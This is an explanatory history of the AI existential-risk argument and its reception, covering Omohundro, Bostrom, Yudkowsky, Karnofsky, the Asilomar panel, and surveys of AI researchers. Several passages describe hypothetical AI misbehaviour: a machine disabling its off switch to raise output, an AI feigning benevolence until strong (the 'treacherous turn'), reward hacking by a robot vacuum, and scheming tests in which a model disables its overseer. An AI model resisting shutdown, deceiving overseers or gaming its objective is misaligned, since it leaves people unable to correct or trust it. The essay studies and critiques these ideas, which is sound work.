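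The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical version of the thesis. He argues that if it were true, people could not regard education and enlightenment as ways of making anyone morally better. One answer is that human students already have some sympathy for others, and education shows them where to apply it. A mind with no sympathy could learn the same facts and still not care about others.

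Still, the thesis is only about which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a bad one. Engineers do not pick goals at random, and systems that learn from human writing absorb a great deal about what people care about. But reasoning about possible minds cannot settle whether such a system also adopts those concerns as its own.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), presented at a conference on general AI, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. His example was a robot that only plays chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win more games. It would also resist changes to its goal, since a robot that no longer cared about chess would play less of it.

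A small calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows why the goal hardly matters. A machine has 100 days to work and makes one unit of something each day. Every night there is a 1% chance that its owner switches it off for good. If it simply works, its expected output is

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 63 units.

If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it makes 99 units, whether they are paperclips, proofs or doses of vaccine.

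Besides the goal, the result depends on the length of the job and on the machine scoring its actions only by output. With these numbers, disabling the switch increases total output only for jobs of 15 days or more. If the machine also subtracted 50 units for disobeying its owner, it would leave the switch alone. Designers can add a penalty like that, but they have to think of every action that needs one and make each penalty large enough.

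Yudkowsky had described the same effect in 2001 under the name "convergent subgoals". He noted that it was weaker for a goal the AI could complete once and for all, and that an AI whose goal was to shut itself down would not try to survive. He concluded that such subgoals were "not a killer problem", because an AI that wanted to be Friendly would put Friendliness first. Omohundro did not contradict this, since he was writing about AI without precautions. The disagreement is over how likely the precautions are to work.

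Bostrom had given the best-known example, the paperclip factory, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It has the same structure as the Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe, but its sillier goal makes the point clearer. Such a machine would harm people only because they need the same energy and materials it does. Yudkowsky and colleagues summed this up as "Indifference, Not Malice" in 2010.

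In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected small mistakes in the laboratory to give warning of large ones. He reversed that view in 2010, when he and his co-authors also wrote that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because it would know that people would otherwise destroy it.

This is possible, and it is a serious problem for anyone testing an AI by watching it. But it also makes the worry hard to refute. If bad behaviour in a test supports the worry and good behaviour does nothing to weaken it, the test is useless. Researchers need better evidence to get around this, for example from examining the system's internal workings or comparing how it behaves with and without signs that someone is watching.

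### What Oxford added

Bostrom belonged to the same circles as Yudkowsky, but he had a doctorate in philosophy and, from 2005, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute gave some people from the mailing lists a university affiliation, including Hanson, who became a research associate. Bostrom also worked with Yudkowsky, who had never been to college, on a chapter explaining AI safety to university readers. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) is a draft of that chapter, written for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*.

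In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that if superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both. The paper did not call for a halt.

His book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, put the scattered arguments into one systematic account. It separates several routes to superintelligence, including AI, copied brains and genetic improvement. It also breaks Good's intelligence explosion into parts:

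rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. An intelligence explosion still depends on effort growing faster than difficulty, but critics could now dispute the two quantities separately.

Bostrom treated methods of control in the same way, setting them out and then looking for ways each might fail. People could limit what an AI can do, perhaps by cutting it off from the internet or installing tripwires that shut it down, or they could try to shape its goals. An AI with the goal "make us smile" could paralyse people's faces into grins. If the goal were changed to "make us happy", it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the case in which an AI behaves well while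 it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

Bostrom argued that an AI might know what its designers had intended and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. He was replying to the objection that the examples are cartoonish and that a system that understood English would know nobody meant those things.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly made the argument more precise. He had no experiments on superintelligence, since nobody could do any, and he wrote in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". But a critic could now attack a particular premise in a published book instead of piecing the argument together from hundreds of blog posts.

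### Posts, comments and donors

Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 with the Oxford institute's sponsorship. Yudkowsky wrote nearly every day for about two years, mainly about probability, the psychology of error and how to change one's mind. In 2009 he moved this work to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted on what they read. He banned discussion of AI risk there for the first few months because he wanted the community to form around rational thinking.

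Comments served as peer review. Below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader whom others addressed as Shane Legg wrote that Yudkowsky's strategy was risky. He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would finish too late, after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Another reader replied that there was no point in being first with a plan that nobody knew to be safe. A third called the whole method "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness". Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later.

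Few journals would have produced that exchange, or published it within days. But a journal editor can make an author answer a reviewer before the paper appears, whereas Yudkowsky could ignore any comment. The people who voted had also chosen to read him.

The longest of these disputes took place in late 2008, and the institute published it in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few deep insights, improve itself very quickly and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected ability to come from many separate pieces of knowledge, which firms would copy and trade, so that the whole economy would speed up together. The debate ended without agreement. The difference matters because, if Hanson is right, no single badly designed AI would get the chance to take over, though people might still gradually lose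 their influence.

Private donors paid for almost everything. The investor Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Summits, public conferences that began at Stanford in 2006. The sums were small enough that in 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley. Recruits came through the summits, a visiting fellows programme and the websites. Many also came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction by Yudkowsky. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, several of today's prominent researchers say it helped bring them into the field. At the end of 2012 the institute sold its name and the summits, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

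Even sympathetic readers had trouble finding the argument in this material. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. But Goertzel (2010) complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that nobody had written down a clear case for the institute's central claim, so one "has to construct it oneself". In the version he constructed, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve very fast and end up with values that left no room for people. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he didn't accept them.

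### Karnofsky's critique

The most influential criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good. In May 2012 he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong and advised people not to donate to the institute.

Karnofsky doubted that a theory of Friendliness would make anyone safer. If programmers built an enormously powerful AI to follow such a theory, a single error could be fatal, and he thought errors were likely in a theory that nobody could test first.

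He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A very intelligent AI could work the same way, offering plans that people were free to ignore.

Finally, he argued that the institute's scenario needed many separate things to be true. For example, if five independent steps were each 80% likely, the chance of all five happening would be only 33%. This is a fair warning against detailed stories, but it can also lead people to underestimate the risk. The steps may not be independent, and if several routes lead to disaster, the chance of at least one of them is higher than the chance of any particular one.

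He was harsher about the organisation itself. He wrote that it had few accomplishments and little support from outside experts, and that its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having achieved much to support that belief.

Yudkowsky replied in June to the argument about tools. He argued that Google Maps is safe because everyone agrees what a good route is and the driver can see all of it. An AI planning a cure for cancer would have to search an immense number of plans and would need a standard for judging them. Writing that standard would be much the same problem as Friendliness, and the user might not understand the plan well enough to spot its flaws. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's director, responded to the rest of Karnofsky's criticism. He accepted most of what Karnofsky had said about the institute's past competence and admitted that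 it had not answered the other objections clearly in writing.

Both men turned out to be partly right about tools. Companies later sold language models that only answered questions, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. But customers wanted the work done for them, so the companies then connected the models to other software that let them carry out tasks.

LessWrong's readers made the critique one of the highest-rated posts on the site, which suggests they wanted more than agreement. Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of the critique. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020.

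### The community as an object of study

By the 2020s social scientists were studying these people as a community. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked how the field produces what it regards as knowledge and sustains itself. They borrowed the idea of an epistemic culture from sociologists who study how scientists in different laboratories come to accept a result. They traced the origins of the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good). Then they examined the places where members develop those ideas and pass them on.

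There were four such sites, which Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed worked with several of her co-authors, lists on its page for her talk about the research:

- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
- forecasting of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the four support one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, take career advice from people she meets there and join a company that builds language models, where she reads safety papers first posted on the same forums. She meets the same assumptions at each stage and may mistake their repetition for independent confirmation.

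This account plausibly explains how a belief could spread further than its evidence justifies. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth. Physicists and economists also train their own students, read their own journals and hire one another, so without a comparison it is hard to say how unusual AI safety is. The way a belief spread also does not show whether it is true.

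Their article appeared in a special issue whose editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The editors' politics were very different from Yudkowsky's, but like him they thought that some questions about AI would be considered only outside the discipline.

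### Outsiders and insularity

For the first decade or so, outsiders had an advantage. Unlike AI researchers, Yudkowsky had no professional reputation to lose by discussing superintelligence. Conventional publishing was hardly an option. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the work as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

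That excuse is weaker now. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to a leading training programme for new researchers have risen about twentyfold in three years. Many researchers still prefer to post their findings on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take three months, which is a very long time in AI. Krueger heard weaker reasons when he asked researchers in 2023. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

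This insularity leads to some wasted effort. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, keep rediscovering methods already published. It also affects funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and a researcher who thinks the whole concern is mistaken has few comparable places to apply. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too, so the complaint about insularity comes partly from people who have the same funder.

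How people define the field also affects who counts as an outsider. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They argue that the field's own researchers and organisations often talk as if it were about catastrophic risks. That narrower definition excludes someone who studies biased hiring software, along with her knowledge of how automated systems fail.

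*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) provides some evidence that people in the field do not all think alike. It reports 17 interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, and finds more disagreement than outsiders may suppose. The interviewer asked people to give their own views and not defer to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than they would show when deciding what to fund. They could also disagree about a great deal and still share the assumptions that brought them into the field.

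The sharpest version of the charge concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were sincere and had grown fond of their animals, but they relied on striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and described the apes' behavior in words that assumed human thoughts. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in papers on scheming and noted that most were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected superintelligence soon.

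The comparison with chimpanzee research is fair about method. If researchers tell a model to pursue its goal at all costs and it then disables its overseer, they need to repeat the test without that instruction to learn whether the instruction caused the behaviour. The comparison is less useful as a forecast, because a chimpanzee's abilities stayed the same however long the research went on, while each new AI model can do more than the last. A result that was once an artefact of the test may later be real.

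Several of the paper's authors worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, so they were not hostile outsiders. The ape research had a similar critic in Herbert Terrace of Columbia University, who had set out to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences. He changed his mind when he reviewed his own videotapes and saw that the teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did.

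## How AI researchers came to examine the argument

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Sebastian Thrun, whose team built a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, and Oren Etzioni, who later became a prominent critic of Bostrom.

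### The panel at Asilomar

The panel talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, qualified the comparison by noting that the biologists had paused some experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

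The panel worked in three subgroups. One looked at problems that might arise soon, and wanted more research on privacy, on handing control back and forth between people and machines, and on malicious software that learns. Its members knew of no such software yet, but they pictured programs that would study a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. Another subgroup dealt with legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes an expensive mistake, and how people will respond to machines that appear to care about them.

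The remaining subgroup examined the pace of AI and the fear of losing control of it. The panel as a whole was sceptical of an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup advised researchers to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Even so, some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and many saw value in research on how to check what complex systems might do.

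Horvitz and Selman did not explain why scientists felt comfortable. A LessWrong user who posted about their report had not yet found anything from the panel to justify its position. The complaint was fair, because the nearest thing to a reason in the report is the slow pace of progress, which is relevant only to when powerful AI would arrive.

### Machines that could see

Selman described how opinion had changed in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, which was founded in 2014 and works on risks from powerful technologies. He recalled that in 2009 the panel had found the outsiders' warnings too alarmist and had seen no great urgency. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically.

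His main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work, after more than fifty years. Researchers had already developed methods for reasoning and planning that needed a description of the surroundings as input. A planning program could work out how to clear a table if someone typed in the position of every cup, but a robot with a camera could not reliably find the cups. Once neural networks could find them, decades of earlier work on planning became more useful.

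Few researchers had foreseen this advance. According to Selman, the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed computers and data sets several orders of magnitude larger, and many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime. If the panel's members could not foresee the biggest advance in their own field a few years ahead, they had little reason to be confident about an intelligence explosion decades away.

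Selman did not claim that human-level AI was close. He gave the example of a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and asked whether machines could work out what "it" referred to. Language models can now usually do this. He also reported no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could keep a dangerous experiment inside a sealed laboratory, but face recognition already existed and would be much harder to restrict.

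Selman is a good witness because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. But he was writing for an organisation that already took the risk seriously, and he did not say how many colleagues had changed their minds.

### Puerto Rico and Stanford

At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and people who worked on long-term risk. Participants helped draft a research agenda, which also served as the basis for an open letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published the agenda in AAAI's magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

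Researchers divided the technical work on AI safety into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means that those requirements are the right ones. Security means keeping outsiders from tampering with the system. Control means that people can still correct the system after it starts running.

An example from Russell and Norvig's textbook shows why verification isn't enough. A robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. Engineers could prove that the robot met its requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. A proof cannot catch this mistake because the mathematics doesn't include what the owner really wants.

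Russell and colleagues then applied the same four headings to hypothetical machines that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. One problem concerns a machine that designs its own successor and might try to prove that the successor will reason correctly. If the successor uses the same rules of reasoning, the machine would in effect have to prove that its own rules are sound, and the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. On this problem they cited a report from MIRI, so an agenda that AI professors had helped to write now included work from outside the discipline.

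They did not claim that such machines were likely. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but it is a hand-picked case, and plenty of experts have been right to call something impossible. The insurance argument is stronger, but nobody in 2015 knew whether research on existing systems would help with machines of an unknown design, whereas an insurance policy reliably pays out.

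Horvitz had meanwhile decided that one panel was too short-lived for the subject. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described a permanent programme at Stanford University, with a new study about every five years and a public archive. Its topics included privacy, warfare and loss of control. Horvitz wrote that studies of loss of control could help either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He also thought delays in adopting useful AI would probably continue to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised.

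Many of the same people stayed involved in the programme. In 2024, Peter Stone and Sheila McIlraith, the past and incoming chairs of the Stanford committee, joined Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues in proposing ten priorities for AI research and policy in *Now, Later, and Lasting*. Both had been on the 2008–2009 panel.

### Five risks that need no superintelligence

In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, another member of that panel, gave the reasons that had been missing in 2009. They argued that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For some problems, each added element doubles the number of possibilities to check, so a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more elements.

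This limit is real, and it counts against the idea that a machine's intelligence could grow without bound. It gives much less reason to think that machines will stay close to human ability, because people face the same limits and nothing in the theory implies that the maximum is near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves noted that nobody had explored the question formally, and they allowed that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability.

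They were more worried about systems already coming into use. They pointed out that an automated system with access to financial markets or large weapons "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They described five kinds of risk.

The first risk was bugs. Engineers know how to test an aircraft's autopilot thoroughly, but a system that learns from data is harder to test, particularly for situations its designers never thought of. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested adding a second process that monitors the system and intervenes when it doesn't behave as its designers intended.

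The next concern was cyberattacks. Attackers can break into an AI system as they would any other computer, but they can also tamper with the examples it learns from. A program trained on corrupted examples might misbehave even if its code has no errors.

Dietterich and Horvitz named the third risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 mph, endangering everybody on the road. The passenger didn't add "safely and legally" because any human driver would have understood that. Dietterich and Horvitz thought that many stories about superintelligence were versions of this problem, and that the remedy was a machine that works out what people mean and asks when it is unsure. That would help with the car, but it wouldn't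 answer Bostrom's point that a machine could know what people meant and still pursue something else.

The fourth risk arises when people and machines share control. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot in an emergency may not know what the plane has been doing, and this has led to accidents. The fifth risk is that automation might widen the economic gap between those who profit from it and everyone else. Dietterich and Horvitz said that computer scientists could not deal with this risk alone.

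### The robot and the vase

The next step was to find experiments that researchers could run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, describes five problems that could be studied on ordinary machine learning systems. Most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI. They set aside the debate about superintelligence and used a cleaning robot as their main example.

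Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. In this example, with made-up numbers, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per second. Going straight through the vase takes 4 seconds and scores 6, while going around takes 7 seconds and scores 3. The robot will break the vase, because breaking it doesn't lower the score.

Deducting 5 points for a broken vase would reverse the result, but designers would need a similar penalty for everything else the robot shouldn't break. Amodei and his colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. The simplest version compares the room before and after the task. This fails because it also gives the robot a reason to stop other people from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing.

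To test this, Amodei and his colleagues suggested keeping the robot's goal the same, giving it a new random set of obstacles each time, and seeing whether it avoids things that nobody told it to avoid. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind built a set of small simulated worlds for such tests. In one, an agent has to push a box out of its way, and two standard learning programs tended to push the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved back.

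Experiments on simple programs were an important change from the thought experiments, because they could show publicly that a proposed penalty failed. Success would be harder to interpret, because a penalty that stops a simple program from breaking vases might not stop a far more capable one that searched for loopholes, and these experiments can't show whether it would.

### Asking the experts

Researchers had been asking one another about the danger for decades. In a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would match adult human intelligence. About half of those who answered a further question called the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a conference in 2006, 41% of 123 respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human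 intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe these earlier polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of 549 people invited, 170 answered. The median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing by 2040. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

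The groups disagreed a great deal, however:

| Group | Answers | 50% chance by (median) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

Attendees of the conferences on general AI supplied 42% of the answers and were the most worried, which raised the overall figure. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events for the first two groups. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three answers, too few to show whether those who didn't reply thought differently.

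Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI used the 8% figure from the most-cited authors, rather than the 18%, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He also warned against relying on any of these forecasts, because people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting it.

In 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI's elected fellows. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

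Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself had answered that it was "more than 25 years" away, and he was still worried. They noted that one could equally report that 75% of the fellows thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that more than half of the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had put at least a 15% chance on a bad or extremely bad outcome.

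Dafoe and Russell were right that people can worry about something more than 25 years away, as they do about the climate. But their own evidence was thin, since "more than half" of 29 people may be only 15, and that figure includes outcomes much milder than catastrophe. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data.

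AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

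The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance that machines could do every task and, separately, every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The last column gives the estimated chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Not everyone answered every question.

| Year of survey | People | All tasks | All occupations | Extinction or disempowerment, median (mean) |
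|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | no comparable figure |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% (15.7%) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (16.2%) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (18.3%) |

The doubling of the median in the last column makes the change look larger than it was. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. The share who did was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 for all the wordings combined. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

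### How the question changes the answer

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet in 2023 the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart, more than three times the shift in the task forecast between 2016 and 2024. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. One possible explanation is that questions about surgeons, truck drivers and other specific jobs, which came before the question about occupations, reminded people how hard the work is.

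Smaller changes also affect the results. Half the respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines that could do every task, and the others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. The first method put such machines 17 years away, and the second 34. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the same answers gave a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081, because a few people named very distant years.

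The questions about extinction have a similar problem. In 2023 some respondents gave a mean estimate of 16.2% for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Others gave a mean estimate of 19.4% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and with 1,321 answers to the first and 661 to the second, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

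Grace and colleagues cite an even more extreme case, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave far lower numbers. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may give steadier answers, but they also have no record of past extinctions to base their estimates on.

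Portfolio reports a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3%, answering an open question, named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can think catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about something already happening. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

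### Who answers

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event at Harvard University were asked a slightly changed version of the extinction question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably already interested in the subject. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher numbers, though it's unclear whether thinking about the risk made them more worried or the reverse.

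Experts' forecasts are not consistently earlier or later than those of other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports three groups' predictions of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, predicted 2028, the median expert predicted 2030, and the public predicted 2037.

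About 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey responded. If half of them give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the share of all invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't respond. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Large surveys of specialists often have low response rates, but that doesn't remove the uncertainty.

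The sample also misses many of the people closest to the most advanced systems, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys. Interviews with company staff cannot easily fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve conversations with current and former employees that the nonprofit Palisade Research published. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at no less than 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

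### New evidence, or new money and status

AI researchers had mostly left the question to outsiders. They may have taken it up because they saw new evidence, or because the subject had become respectable and better funded.

Researchers' forecasts suggest that evidence changed their minds, at least about timing. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they expected machines to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier between surveys taken before and after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had added four conferences and journals to its sample by then, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. Money is a poor explanation for such a sudden change among thousands of researchers, few of whom can have had grants for safety work. General excitement about ChatGPT might explain some of it.

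But evidence explains the worry less well. While the forecast date moved by 13 years, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being right. Researchers had learned that machines were improving faster than expected, but had seen little evidence of what would happen if machines surpassed people.

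Money and status better explain who chose to work on the problem and say so openly. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, most of it donated by Elon Musk, which gave academics a practical reason to write about safety. Russell's reputation made it easier for younger researchers to do so without seeming eccentric. Researchers influenced by money or status could still be sincere. About half the respondents to Michie's poll had already been unwilling to call the risk of a takeover negligible, so some of the later change was probably people saying publicly what others in their field had long thought.

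Turnover among researchers may also explain some of the shift in opinion. AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so its results cannot show whether individual researchers changed their minds. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many were probably not in the field when the panel met at Asilomar.

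## How famous names, open letters and the press spread the concern

Most people first heard the argument about superintelligence from a physicist or a businessman, not from an AI researcher. The argument got shorter and reached more people at each step, as well-known people who had read it repeated it in a sentence or two, reporters quoted them, and officials cited the reports.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

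In May 2014, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by four scientists. Hawking was a cosmologist, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher, but the headline named only Hawking. They argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

Other outlets shortened it further, as in TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. The four scientists had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only as an example of recent progress, along with self-driving cars. TechRadar named all four authors in the text, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought the warning was Hawking's alone and was about Siri.

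In the article, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) complained that little serious research on the problem took place outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky's MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it publicised the article. Hawking and his co-authors were therefore asking the public to support a small circle that most of them already belonged to.

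That December a BBC reporter asked Hawking about an upgrade to his speech system, which used a simple kind of AI. He replied that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". His reason was much the same as I. J. Good's, and he added that people could not keep up because biological evolution is slow.

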